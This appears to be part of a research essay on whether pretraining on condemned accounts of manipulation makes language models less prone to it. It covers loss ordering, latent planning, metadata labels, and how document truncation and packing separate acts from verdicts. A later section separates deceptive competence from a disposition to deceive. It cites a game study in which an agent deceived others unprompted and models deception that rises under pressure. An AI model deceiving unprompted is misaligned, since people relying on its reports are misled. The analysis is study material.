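For a passage of n tokens, the training loss is:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed from t = 1 to t = n

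Here xₜ is the token at position t, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it, and θ is the model's parameters. The term p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, which the minus sign turns into a large loss. If the model gives "wicked" a probability of 0.5 in "It was a wicked thing to do", that token adds 0.69 to the loss, but at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.61. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a 196-billion-parameter model, gives the same formula.

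Each prediction uses only the tokens to its left, which is why order matters. Call the bare report of Rudd's swindle S, and the sentence calling it wicked V, for verdict. If the narrator gives the verdict first, the loss splits into two parts:

−log p(V) − log p(S | V)

If the narrator gives it last, the parts are:

−log p(S) − log p(V | S)

If the narrator condemns the swindle before describing it, the model predicts every word of the description with the condemnation in its context. It might learn, for example, that narrators who open by condemning a fraud tend to dwell on the victim and skip the details of the forgery. If the condemnation comes after the description S, the loss on S is −log p(S), the same as if the narrator had never passed judgement, because the model predicts each word only from the words before it.

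The closing verdict teaches the model that blame tends to follow a swindle, which supports the premise that a model learns the frame along with the strategy. But the hopeful argument also needs the judgement to be active when the model acts. A model acts in the same left-to-right order, so blame becomes the likely next sentence only after Mrs Tansley has written the cheque.

Some developers now train models to predict slightly further ahead. StepFun added three small modules that predict the tokens two, three and four places ahead, mainly to speed up generation. Those modules wouldn't reach Rudd's verdict from the swindle, because even its last word, "Leeds", is five places before "wicked", counting each word and the full stop as one token.

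### How later words shape the reading of earlier ones

The order argument is about predictions, but training also changes the network's internal computations. At each token the network computes *hidden states*, long lists of numbers that can be used at later positions. When the model predicts "wicked" badly, training adjusts both the computation at that point and the earlier ones that produced the hidden states for Rudd, the letter and the cheque. So a closing verdict can train the network to represent a swindle, even before the verdict appears, in a way that makes blame easier to predict.

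Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much a model gains from training its hidden states to help predict later tokens. They trained one small model with the GPT-2 design in the ordinary way, and another in which the loss at one token couldn't adjust the hidden states of earlier tokens. The restricted model could still read those hidden states, but nothing trained it to prepare them for later use. Its average loss was 3.40 per token, against 3.28 for the ordinary model. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the restricted model still got about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text.

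Wu and colleagues use *breadcrumbs* for features that the network computes to predict the next word and that also happen to help later, and *pre-caching* for computing something that is useful only later. They found that networks learn to pre-cache when a task requires it, as in an artificial number problem that the restricted model mostly failed. In ordinary text, pre-caching mattered more as models grew, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But their training sequences were only 64 tokens long, roughly the length of Rudd's swindle plus its verdict, so the experiment can't show what happens when the verdict comes a chapter later.

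The breadcrumbs hypothesis could support the hopeful argument. To predict the swindle well, a network has to track that the letter is false and that Mrs Tansley believes it. Those facts also make the blame predictable, so the network may need little preparation specifically for it. But they are just as useful for predicting Rudd's next move.

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's hidden state contains enough information to reproduce the next paragraph. The researchers had Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture. They copied the hidden states from a single token into an otherwise blank prompt and let the model continue. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the continuation's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 for tokens before the paragraph break and 0.48 for the break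 itself.

If a condemnation starts a new paragraph, then, the hidden states during the swindle may contain little trace of it. But blame follows more naturally from a swindle than Mayan architecture does from blockchain, so some trace might appear sooner. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task, and that its predictions draw most on recent computations.

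A trace of future text in a model's hidden states may also have no effect on what the model writes. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that, in ordinary prose, a simple classifier reading the hidden states could predict the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone. In rhyming couplets, however, the classifier could often identify the second line's rhyme at the end of the first line in the larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at that line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the replacement produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, it had almost no effect, because those models were still taking the rhyme from the first line's rhyming word.

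A moral judgement that a researcher finds in a model's hidden states may likewise have no effect on what the model writes. Pushing a model's activity along the moral directions that Yu, Yi and colleagues found did change its answers, but these were answers to moral questions, not steps in a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter standard, under which a model is planning only if its representation of a later word causes that word to appear and also shapes the words before it. Qwen-3 14B meets this standard when it completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because it already represents "accountant". Even at that size, planning several tokens ahead was rare. They cite earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" as a rhyme and then wrote a line to fit it.

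Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason pretraining may produce little planning. The model always receives the correct next token, whatever it predicted, so failing to prepare does little harm. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own output, may reward planning more. Planning also increased with model size in their experiments, and today's leading models are probably much larger than Qwen-3 14B.

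However, more planning wouldn't necessarily make a model more restrained. A model that plans backwards from a word writes a passage in which the word will fit, so if it planned to write "It was a wicked thing to do", it would first need to describe a wicked act.

### A passage as a mixture of frames

A model usually starts writing before anyone has told it what the moral frame is, so it has to work from clues. One way to describe this is to treat the probability of a passage as a mixture:

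p(x) = Σ p(f) p(x | f), summed over all frames f

Here x is the passage and f is a frame, such as condemnation or neutral instruction. The term p(f) is the share of such passages that have frame f, and p(x | f) is the probability of this particular passage among those that do. Once the model has seen an opening, some frames become more likely than others, and Bayes' rule gives the new shares:

p(f | opening) = p(f) p(opening | f) ÷ p(opening)

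Suppose that 80% of the manipulative passages in a collection condemn the manipulation and the other 20% are neutral. A bare instructional opening, such as "To forge a bank letter, start with the letterhead", has a probability of 0.05 among the condemning passages and 0.5 among the neutral ones. (Real sentences are far less probable than this, but only the ratio matters.) Condemning passages with that opening make up 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 of the collection, and neutral ones make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. So about 29% of the passages with that opening (0.04 ÷ 0.14) condemn the manipulation.

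So a developer could truthfully report that four-fifths of the manipulation in the training text is condemned, even though a model that had learned the text perfectly would assign condemnation a probability of less than a third after an opening like this. If another sentence were also ten times as likely in neutral text, regardless of what came before it, the probability of condemnation would drop to about 4%. By contrast, a chaplain's heading that was twenty times as likely on condemning text would raise the original 80% to nearly 99%.

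The calculation also suggests what kind of extra condemnation would help:

| Share of passages that condemn | Probability of the opening in condemning text | Probability of the opening in neutral text | Condemned share after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 66% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% |

In the middle row, the developer makes condemnation much more common without changing its style. In the bottom row, condemnation is no more common than at the start, but more of the condemning passages open like instructions and pass judgement later. The two changes have almost the same effect. If people who want help with fraud tend to ask for plain instructions, adding more sermons may be an inefficient way to reach them.

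If each passage has exactly one frame, the formula is a fact about probability, and a perfect predictor would have to follow it. Real networks only approximate perfect prediction, and they don't need to contain a list of frames to do so. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) mentions in passing a related theory that treats learning from examples in a prompt as Bayesian inference about which task or kind of text the model is dealing with.

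The mixture also leaves out the fact that a single network handles both the sermons and the manuals, so a judgement it learned from one could affect how it continues the other. If that happened often, a model would write more disapproving text after an instructional opening than the formula predicts. The closest general evidence on whether this happens comes from experiments in which researchers labelled the training text.

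### What labels change

In a study first released in 2023, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about famous people, whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. Some documents were definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as Cleopatra, and each definition began with one of two tags. The tags were random strings with no initial meaning. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while those with the other tag never did.

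The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. Afterward, the model answered questions about a new alias better if its definition had carried the reliable tag. They call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it also appeared in models from other families.

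The model learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, with practically identical training losses, but it relied on one kind more than the other when answering questions. This matters for moral framing because it means a label can affect how a model uses a passage without affecting how well the model can reproduce it.

The result was also fragile. On the direct test, which asked who an alias referred to, the effect appeared only when the name came last in the definition. Definitions with a tag the model had never seen also did better on that test than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers couldn't explain. They also replaced the tags with the ordinary words "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" statements better on questions about whom an alias referred to, but not on questions about details such as the country where the person had lived. All of the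 data was artificial.

Condemnation might not work like the unreliable tag, which marked statements that were useless for predicting anything else. Calling Rudd wicked doesn't make the account of his method less accurate, since the forged letter worked. A newspaper that condemned him while carefully explaining what he did would be a reliable source on forgery, so this kind of learning would not lead a model to discount it.

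Studies of *metadata conditioning* use real web text. Metadata is information about a document, such as its web address or a quality score. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source site, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. They excluded the label from the loss, so the model learned to use it without having to predict it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

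The final stretch of training without labels was essential. When Gao and colleagues kept the labels throughout training and then tested the model without them, its average score was 50.3, against 55.7 for ordinary training. The model had come to depend on the missing labels. Something similar could happen to a model trained on text in which moral judgement appeared only under headings that labelled it.

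*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports less success. A model trained with full web addresses reached the baseline's score with 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion when the test prompt included five worked examples, but showed no clear gain without examples. Whole-number quality scores and broad topic labels didn't speed up training, and adding a quality score to the web address left the model slightly worse than the baseline. The team also tried Gao and colleagues' method and found no improvement, perhaps because the two studies used different data, models and tests.

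The dependence on long prompts fits the mixture account. A model that has learned to sort text into groups needs enough clues to tell which group a text belongs to, and a short question may not supply them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* cites an earlier study on artificial data, by Higuchi and colleagues, in which labels during training even made performance worse on short prompts.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, is the most relevant to closing verdicts because it tested labels at the start and at the end of documents. At the start, finer quality scores, with two digits instead of one, did help, and saved about as much training as web addresses did. At the end, the model had to predict the label after reading the document. The best of these closing labels, detailed topic descriptions and one-digit quality scores, saved about 20%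 of the training tokens. Two-digit scores gave no clear benefit there, though the model learned to predict them very accurately.

The researchers also trained classifiers to identify each document's topic from a model's hidden states at the hundredth token, or at the last token of shorter documents. Accuracy was among the highest for models trained with a web address or a detailed topic description at the end of each document, even though in most documents that label came after the hundredth token. This is fairly direct evidence that training on words at the end of a text can change how a network represents the beginning, as the order argument's qualification predicts. By analogy, a moral at the end of a fable might teach a model to read the fable in moral terms from the start, provided both are in the same training sequence.

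StepFun put labels for content type, language, domain and source at the start of its training text. The loss covered both the labels and the text for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, and only the text after that. StepFun explains why labels should help but doesn't compare its model with one trained without them, so its choice shows that the method is practical at a large scale but not how well it works.

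### How far a label resembles a moral judgement

A web address identifies where a document came from, and only indirectly indicates what anyone thinks of it. Gao and colleagues tested whether the address's meaning mattered by replacing each site name with a random string, using the same string for every document from that site. The average score stayed at 56.7. For this purpose, labels evidently work by showing the model which documents belong together.

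Condemnation could help the model predict text in the same way, because it tends to appear alongside other features, such as sympathy for the victim or a lack of practical detail. But if it only helped the model group similar texts, any string of letters that reliably appeared in the same places could replace "this was wicked". The model would have learned to recognise a kind of writing without learning a reason against swindling.

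A quality score looks more like a judgement because it ranks some documents above others, but it rates the page rather than the people in it. In the two studies by Fan's teams, the scores estimated how educational a page was, based on ratings by a Llama model, so a clear history of forgery might score well and a heartfelt denunciation of it badly. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work by Korbak and others (2023) that came closer to a moral label by putting scores from a model of human preferences in front of the training text. A user could then ask for a high score and get text that people preferred.

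These labels were also much more regular than narrators' moral judgements. Fan's teams attached them to about 90% of their training sequences, always in the same place and format. Narrators judge irregularly and in their own words, and some do so jokingly.

The measurements differ too, because the researchers' main tests mostly covered general knowledge and common sense. A higher score on them doesn't show whether a model would deceive someone. Experiments that attach warnings to examples of bad code come closer to testing how a model behaves.

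Gao and colleagues found that putting Wikipedia's address at the start of the prompt made the model's text less toxic, according to an automatic classifier. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site.

The model had learned from both kinds of site, and the address influenced which kind of writing it produced. A moral label might work the same way. If a model learned to associate "this is wicked" with particular conduct, a user could ask for that conduct by using the label.

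## How distance and document cutting separate an act from its condemnation

A verdict at the end of a story can affect how a model represents an earlier swindle only if both are in the same training sequence, and often they aren't. Developers feed text to a model in sequences of a fixed length, which for most of pretraining is far shorter than a novel. *Truncation* means cutting a document so that its parts fall into separate sequences. Whether a cut separates a wrong from its condemnation depends largely on how far apart they are in the text.

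### Where writers put the judgement

A local newspaper might begin its report on Rudd, "A judge has jailed a conman who forged a letter to cheat a woman out of £900." The disapproval is in *conman*, *forged* and *cheat*, at most a few tokens from the act, so almost no cut could separate the two. A fable usually puts its moral in the last line. The moral might come a hundred tokens after the trick in a very short fable, and 700 tokens (roughly 500 words) after it in a longer folk tale.

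Novelists can wait much longer to condemn an act. In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), George Wickham tells Elizabeth Bennet that Mr Darcy robbed him of a promised post in the church. Elizabeth and many first-time readers believe him. Darcy's letter exposes the lie nineteen chapters later. Someone who read only Wickham's chapter would find a charming man with a grievance and no obvious sign that he is lying, so the distance hides the vice as well as the condemnation.

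Other books put the judgement first. Caxton warns about Reynard's tricks in the prologue, then recounts them for the rest of the book.

Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, measured document lengths in public training collections:

| Kind of text | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages, in seven collections | 244 to 614 |
| Sittings of the UK Parliament | 45,251 |
| Books in the Dolma collection | 77,297 |
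| Scanned library books from before 1929 | 135,399 |

These medians depend on the sampling method. The parliamentary figure was almost eight times lower when Freeburg read from the start of a file instead of picking documents at random. But the gap between web pages and books is too large for that to matter much. A typical web page, including any judgement it contains, is shorter than the passage between the trick and the moral in the longer folk tale. *Moby-Dick* is 283,267 tokens long without its chapter headings. In the narrative works Freeburg studied, a chapter or section break came every 3,078 tokens on average.

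### How developers fill a training sequence

Training runs most efficiently when every sequence has the same length, but documents vary in length. The usual solution is *concatenate-and-split*, in which the developer shuffles the documents, joins them end to end with a marker after each one, and cuts the resulting stream every L tokens. L is normally the model's *context window* at that stage of training, the most text it can process at once. One sequence may then hold the end of one document, two whole documents and the start of a fourth. *Packing* is the general term for filling a sequence with several documents or pieces of documents. If a cut falls between Rudd's swindle and the verdict, the model predicts the text of each without access to the other.

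*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a sequence length of 8 and five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Joined in that order, they make 31 tokens, with cuts after the 8th, 16th and 24th. Each cut falls inside a different document, so three of the five are split, although only the 14-token one was too long to fit in a single sequence.

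Their alternative, *best-fit packing*, cuts a document only if it is longer than a sequence:

1. Cut every document longer than L into pieces of L tokens plus a remainder. The 14-token document becomes an 8 and a 6, and the others stay whole.
2. Sort the pieces from longest to shortest, which gives 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2.
3. Put each piece into the sequence with the least free space that can still hold it, and start a new sequence if none can. The 3 joins the 5, and the 2 joins the 6.
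4. Fill any remaining space with blank tokens.

This also takes four sequences and leaves one token blank. The waste is negligible at full scale too. On a web collection of about a billion documents, with sequences of 2,048 tokens, best-fit packing added 6,253 sequences to roughly 260 million.

A developer must also decide whether the model can use earlier documents in a sequence when predicting later ones. With ordinary *causal masking*, the model predicts each token from everything before it in the sequence, including unrelated documents. *Intra-document masking* limits it to earlier tokens from the same document.

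### The chance that a judgement stays in view

Suppose that a trick and its moral are d tokens apart in a long stream, and that the developer cuts the stream every L tokens without regard to where documents begin. The cuts could then fall in any of L equally likely positions relative to the story. If d is less than L, exactly d of those positions put a cut between the trick and the moral. So the chance that the two share a sequence is:

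1 − d/L if d is less than L, and 0 otherwise

When the sequence length L is 2,048 tokens, a moral that comes 700 tokens after the trick has a 34% chance (700 ÷ 2,048) of being cut off from it, so the two stay together 66% of the time. If a crime is exposed 75,000 tokens after it happens, the crime and its exposure never share a sequence when L is 8,192, but they share one 43% of the time when L is 131,072.

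| Distance from act to judgement | L = 2,048 | L = 8,192 | L = 16,384 | L = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens (news report) | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 700 tokens (long folk tale) | 66% | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| 3,078 tokens (average chapter) | 0% | 62% | 81% | 98% |
| 75,000 tokens (novel) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |

Even an accurate count of condemnation in the documents could therefore overstate how often an act and its condemnation appear in the same training sequence. If 80% of the tricks in a collection had a moral, always 700 tokens away, only about 53% of the tricks would be in the same sequence as their moral at L = 2,048.

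The formula treats the frame as a single sentence, so for most books it overstates the chance that a cut will separate the act from its condemnation. A narrator who disapproves of Rudd will probably show it more than once, and only the nearest judgement has to stay in the same piece of text as the act. Loaded verbs like *forged* are almost never separated from the act, because the same word describes and condemns it.

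Best-fit packing keeps any document that fits in one sequence whole, so the folk tale always keeps its moral. It still cuts longer documents, but no longer at random points. If L is 8,192, a story of 10,000 tokens becomes a piece of 8,192 tokens and a piece of 1,808. A moral in the last line ends up in the second piece, so it is always separated from a trick in the first half of the story.

### Losing an opening frame and losing a closing one

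The formula gives the same answer whether the judgement comes before the act or after it, but the consequences differ.

Suppose a swindler's memoir opens with "I am ashamed of everything in this book", and splitting the document puts the chapter on forging letters in a later training sequence. The model then learns to predict instructions for forgery without the author's statement of shame in its context. A request for plain instructions also lacks such a preface, so it may bring out text like this chapter.

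When a cut separates a swindle from its closing frame, the model's predictions of the swindle do not change, but the model does not learn what the verdict would have taught it about the swindle. The verdict starts another sequence, where the model has to predict "It was a wicked thing to do to a woman who had trusted him with her door key" without any text about what "it" was. From this the model learns how disapproval is worded, but little about what to disapprove of.

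Even so, a lost ending does less harm than a story that really ends without blame. If a narrator stops at "Leeds", the end-of-document marker comes next, and the model learns that an account of a swindle can finish there. If a cut removes the verdict, there is no next token to learn from, so the model loses evidence that blame follows swindles but gains no evidence that it doesn't.

Ding and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of what happens when a document is cut off from its opening. A coin toss sets the first token to 0 or 1. Each later token copies the first with probability p, which is above one half, and otherwise takes the opposite value. One predictor trains on whole sequences. The other trains on sequences in which a cut always separates the first token from the rest, so it never learns that the later tokens depend on the first. Even with unlimited data for both, the second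 predictor always does worse on whole sequences.

If p is 0.9, the predictor that trained on whole sequences gives the second token a 0.9 chance of matching the first. The other predictor treats the first token as one more unreliable copy and gives a match only 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²), which makes its expected loss on that token about 8% higher. This gap soon closes when p is high, because the following tokens keep repeating what the first one established. A lower p makes the gap smaller at first, but it lasts longer. By analogy, losing the preface would matter for much longer with a subtle or ironic narrator than with one who calls Rudd a cheat on every page.

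### What truncation did to trained models

Ding and colleagues also trained real models in pairs that differed only in packing. The models in two pairs had 13 billion parameters each and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, one pair at a sequence length of 2,048 and the other at 8,192. The models in a third pair had 7 billion parameters each and trained on 300 billion tokens of code.

Best-fit packing raised the average reading-comprehension score from 46.7% to 48.9% at the shorter length and from 47.1% to 49.0% at the longer one. It helped more when the prompt contradicted something the model had memorised. The score rose from 45.6% to 51.0% on a test where a passage gave a false answer to a familiar question and the model had to answer from the passage, and from 35.6% to 41.6% on a test where the instructions conflicted with what the model had memorised. The code models also made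 fewer references to things they had never defined, and the share of programs with this fault fell from 9.5% to 4.0% on one set of tasks.

These results matter for moral framing because a frame is also earlier text that should govern what follows. Models trained on more broken documents relied less on their context, and they might likewise rely less on a narrator's warning. This is only an analogy, since none of the 22 tasks concerned blame. No published study appears to have measured how truncation affects moral framing. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by comparing how strongly each of a pair of models like these predicts blame after a fraud. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) notes that much is still unknown even about how packing affects models in general.

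General knowledge scores hardly changed, averaging 64.4% and 64.8% at the shorter length. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model can learn a common fact from many documents but can miss a rare fact if a cut splits it. Consistent with this, best-fit packing at the shorter length raised scores by 2.7 points on a set of hard science questions but not on the easy set, whose questions and answers appear together more often on Wikipedia.

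If models learn judgements the way they learn facts, they should still learn that fraud is wrong however much documents are cut, because many short news reports convey it. Cutting could instead affect judgements that take a long story to establish, such as that Wickham's pleasant manner deserves less trust than Darcy's rudeness.

A gentler remedy is to repeat some text on both sides of a cut. *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could split a 4,000-token story into two sequences of 2,048 tokens that share 96 tokens. In tests on small models, the method brought an average improvement of 0.96%, against 0.24% for the baseline methods. The overlap mostly helps when a judgement is very close to the cut. If every sequence in a long text overlapped the next by 96 tokens, a moral 700 tokens from its trick would be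 in the same sequence as the trick 69% of the time, instead of 66%.

### Sequence lengths and packing in 2025 and 2026

Most of pretraining still breaks up novels. Freeburg found from published figures that over 95% of pretraining tokens in the Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families came in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. At that length, *Moby-Dick* becomes 35 fragments. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a model trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens for all of its main pretraining, then on sequences of 32,000 and finally 128,000. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also started at about 4,000, but eventually reached a million.

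*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training that departs from this pattern, with sequences of about 64,000 tokens from the start and a million for the last 11 trillion of 45 trillion tokens. If documents were cut at random, a crime and its exposure 75,000 tokens apart would fall in the same million-token sequence about 93% of the time. The real figure may differ because the developers split "ultra-long" documents beforehand and used best-fit packing for the pieces.

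Packing has changed more widely, which mostly benefits short and medium-length documents. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes best-fit packing into pretraining sequences of 8,192 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4's developers say Ding and colleagues inspired their attempt to reduce truncation. But the older method, concatenate-and-split, is still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using it for pretraining and the stage after it. Its developers switched to best-fit packing only for a final stage with sequences of about 65,000 tokens, where they found it substantially improved performance on long texts.

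*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained its first open-weight model. For 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, the developers cut long documents into sequences of about 16,000 tokens, choosing new random cutting points each time they repeated a document. A judgement one average chapter from the act would share a sequence with it 81% of the time on a single pass, and at least once in two passes 96% of the time. With fixed cuts, the second pass would separate the same acts and judgements as the first. A judgement farther from the act than the sequence length would never share a sequence with it, wherever the cuts fell.

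Beam's later training, which made up about 4% of the total, used sequences of roughly 32,000 and then 512,000 tokens. In these stages, the developers discarded any document that didn't fit and kept the rest whole. No cut therefore separates an act from its judgement, but novels too long for the sequence are left out.

The long sequences can now hold a novel, but developers often fill them with other text. Olmo 3's long documents are scientific PDFs, some with added exercises, and they supplied only about a third of the tokens in the long-context stage. DeepSeek-V4's developers prioritized scientific papers and technical reports. Freeburg traces a decline in books as a share of published training mixtures, from about 15% of the Pile in 2020 to 4.5% for the first LLaMA in 2023 and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024. Dolma 3, Olmo 3's collection, has no separate source of books. Companies that keep their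 training data secret may use many more books. For a model like Olmo 3, though, the only stage long enough to keep Wickham's lie and its exposure together consists largely of text that has no characters like Wickham.

### Frames from a neighbouring document

Packing can also add a frame that no writer intended. Suppose packing places a sermon on honesty just before the barest account of Rudd's swindle. Under causal masking, the model predicts the account with the sermon in context, as if the sermon were a preface. The preceding document could just as easily have been an advertisement for a get-rich-quick course.

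Because developers shuffle the documents, these accidents are unlikely to teach the model a false connection between sermons and swindles, but they could teach it that earlier text is a poor guide to what follows. The marker between documents should reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, with and without masking between documents. At a sequence length of 8,192, masking reduced perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, from 9.07 to 8.08. It also raised the average score on factual questions from 8.0% to 11.0%, but made training about 4% slower.

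*KORMo* (2025) reported a narrower advantage for masking in a comparison on a smaller test model, 44.5% to 43.4%. DeepSeek's developers left masking out of V3 but used it in V4. Freeburg notes that Llama 3's developers said it had "limited impact" in standard pretraining but was important for very long sequences.

A neighbouring document can help a model learn if the two documents are related. When Zhao and colleagues packed similar documents together without masking, the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt improved by 11.6% at the shorter of two sequence lengths. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) likewise found that masking worked best for unrelated documents, but that removing it helped when the documents were related.

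Packing related documents into the same training sequence might bring in judgements that a story leaves to its readers. Many readers of *Gone Girl* judged Amy Dunne in reviews, which are separate documents from the novel. If a developer packed parts of the novel with its reviews, and let the model use both together, some of that judgement would appear in the same sequence as her scheming. Zhao and colleagues' method wouldn't do this as it stands, because it looks for neighbours only within one source, such as books or web pages. The developer would also have to choose the reviews carefully, since many reviewers mainly disliked the ending.

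### Judgements that are in view but far away

Keeping a judgement in the sequence helps only if the model uses text from that far back. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) offers some evidence that models do. It measured prediction loss at different positions in long texts and found that the loss kept falling up to the longest range tested. Distant text was probably improving predictions, but it could do so by supplying names and subject matter rather than an attitude to a character.

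Models have more trouble with tests that require particular information from a long text. One such test, RULER, uses artificial tasks such as finding planted facts and counting words. Olmo 3's larger model scored 96.1 on it with texts of about 4,000 tokens and 79.7 with texts of about 65,000. Gemma 3 27B showed no such drop, though it started lower, at 84.5. In *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B averaged 85.6 over texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens but scored 73.1 at 256,000. Better-chosen training documents raised the score at that length to 77.2.

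The ability is also easy to lose. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the Super model's RULER score for texts of a million tokens fell from 79.9 to 33.5 after further training on sequences of 256,000 tokens. Training on another 9 billion tokens of very long sequences raised it to 81.0.

A RULER task explicitly requires the model to retrieve a distant fact, which makes it easier in one way than reading a novel. When a model reads Reynard's twentieth trick, nothing prompts it to go back to Caxton's prologue. Novels also build up a judgement over many scenes, and combining scattered information is still hard for models. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), even the leading models still have room to improve on OOLONG, a test that requires adding up information from across a long document.

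Freeburg ran a test closer to ordinary reading, on five base models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters. The models predicted passages from novels and essays, given either 768 or 7,936 tokens of earlier text. Removing the chapter headings made the prose that followed harder for every model to predict. If a model could make up for a missing heading by using the earlier chapters, the longer context should have helped more once the headings were gone. Among the four larger models, only the one with 1.7 billion parameters showed this effect clearly enough to meet Freeburg's criterion, and it barely did. The result gives little reason to expect a small model to make up for a missing nearby cue by using text several thousand tokens back, though a chapter heading isn't a moral judgement and today's leading models are much larger.

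## Knowing how to deceive and being disposed to deceive

Suppose a model has trained on many accounts of swindles like Rudd's, some of them cut off before the verdict, and can now write a bank letter that would fool Mrs Tansley. Saying that the model "has learned manipulation" would be fair but ambiguous. It could mean that the model is able to carry out a manipulative strategy (*competence*) or that it tends to use one (*disposition*). A model that forges a convincing letter on request has the competence. It has the disposition only if it also forges letters unasked to help it finish some other task.

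Researchers need different tests for knowing how to deceive and for being disposed to deceive. The points that *Poker Arena* gave for successful bluffs mostly measured competence. In *Four Bridges*, nobody told the informed agent to deceive the others, so its rate of deceit measured a disposition, at least among models playing for points.

A disposition also depends on circumstances, just as a glass is fragile because of what would happen if somebody dropped it. One way to express a model's disposition to deceive is as an average over the situations it meets:

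disposition = Σ p(c) × P(deceive | c), summed over all situations c

Here c is a kind of situation in which nobody has asked for deceit, p(c) is how often it comes up, and P(deceive | c) is how often the model deceives in that situation. Suppose a model deceives 40% of the time in the 1% of its work done under heavy pressure, and 0.1% of the time otherwise. Its overall rate is about 0.5%, and four-fifths of its deceptions happen under heavy pressure. A tester who never put the model under pressure would miss most of them. The formula leaves out how well the model forges when asked, which could be perfect.

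### People who know how it is done

G. K. Chesterton's detective Father Brown is a priest who knows about crime from hearing confessions. In "The Blue Cross", he has to keep a valuable cross away from a thief. He asks in a sweetshop whether he has left a parcel there, knowing that he hasn't, and gives an address in case it turns up. Then he leaves the cross behind, and the shop posts it to safety. He learned the trick from a man who used to do it with stolen handbags. Penitents condemn what they did while describing it, but Brown still learned the method well enough to use it, though he doesn't use it to steal.

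To write *Gone Girl*, Gillian Flynn had to work out how a woman might fake years of diary entries to make the police suspect her husband. The plot gives no reason to think Flynn herself would frame anyone.

A fraud investigator at Mrs Tansley's bank probably knows more about forged letters than Rudd does, because she has to recognise dozens of methods and he needs only one that works. She would be good at fraud, but she would need a motive, such as a debt or a grudge, to take it up.

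Someone can also be disposed to deceive without being very good at it. A small child may deny having looked at a hidden toy and then tell you what it is.

The detective, the novelist and the investigator show that a person can know how to deceive without being disposed to do it. But each had an upbringing before learning how, and a job and reputation to lose afterwards. A base model learns only from its training text, so any restraint it has must come from the same text as its knowledge of how to deceive.

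### Bandura's experiment with the doll

Albert Bandura, the psychologist who described moral disengagement, published an experiment in 1965 that separated learning an act from performing it. He and two colleagues had already run an experiment with 80 nursery-school children, some of whom saw a film in which a man was either rewarded or punished for his aggression, and had called for research that made this distinction.

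In the 1965 experiment, 66 nursery-school children watched a short film of a man attacking an inflatable clown called a Bobo doll. The narrator of Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, a film about this line of research, describes an adult hitting the doll with a mallet, throwing it in the air and kicking it. The acts and the hostile remarks that went with them were new to the children, so a child who reproduced them had probably learned them by watching the man.

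The groups saw different endings. In one, according to Texas Wesleyan University's account, a second adult praised the attacker as a "strong champion". In another, the second adult called him a bully and spanked him with a rolled-up magazine. The third showed no consequences, much like the barest report of Rudd's swindle.

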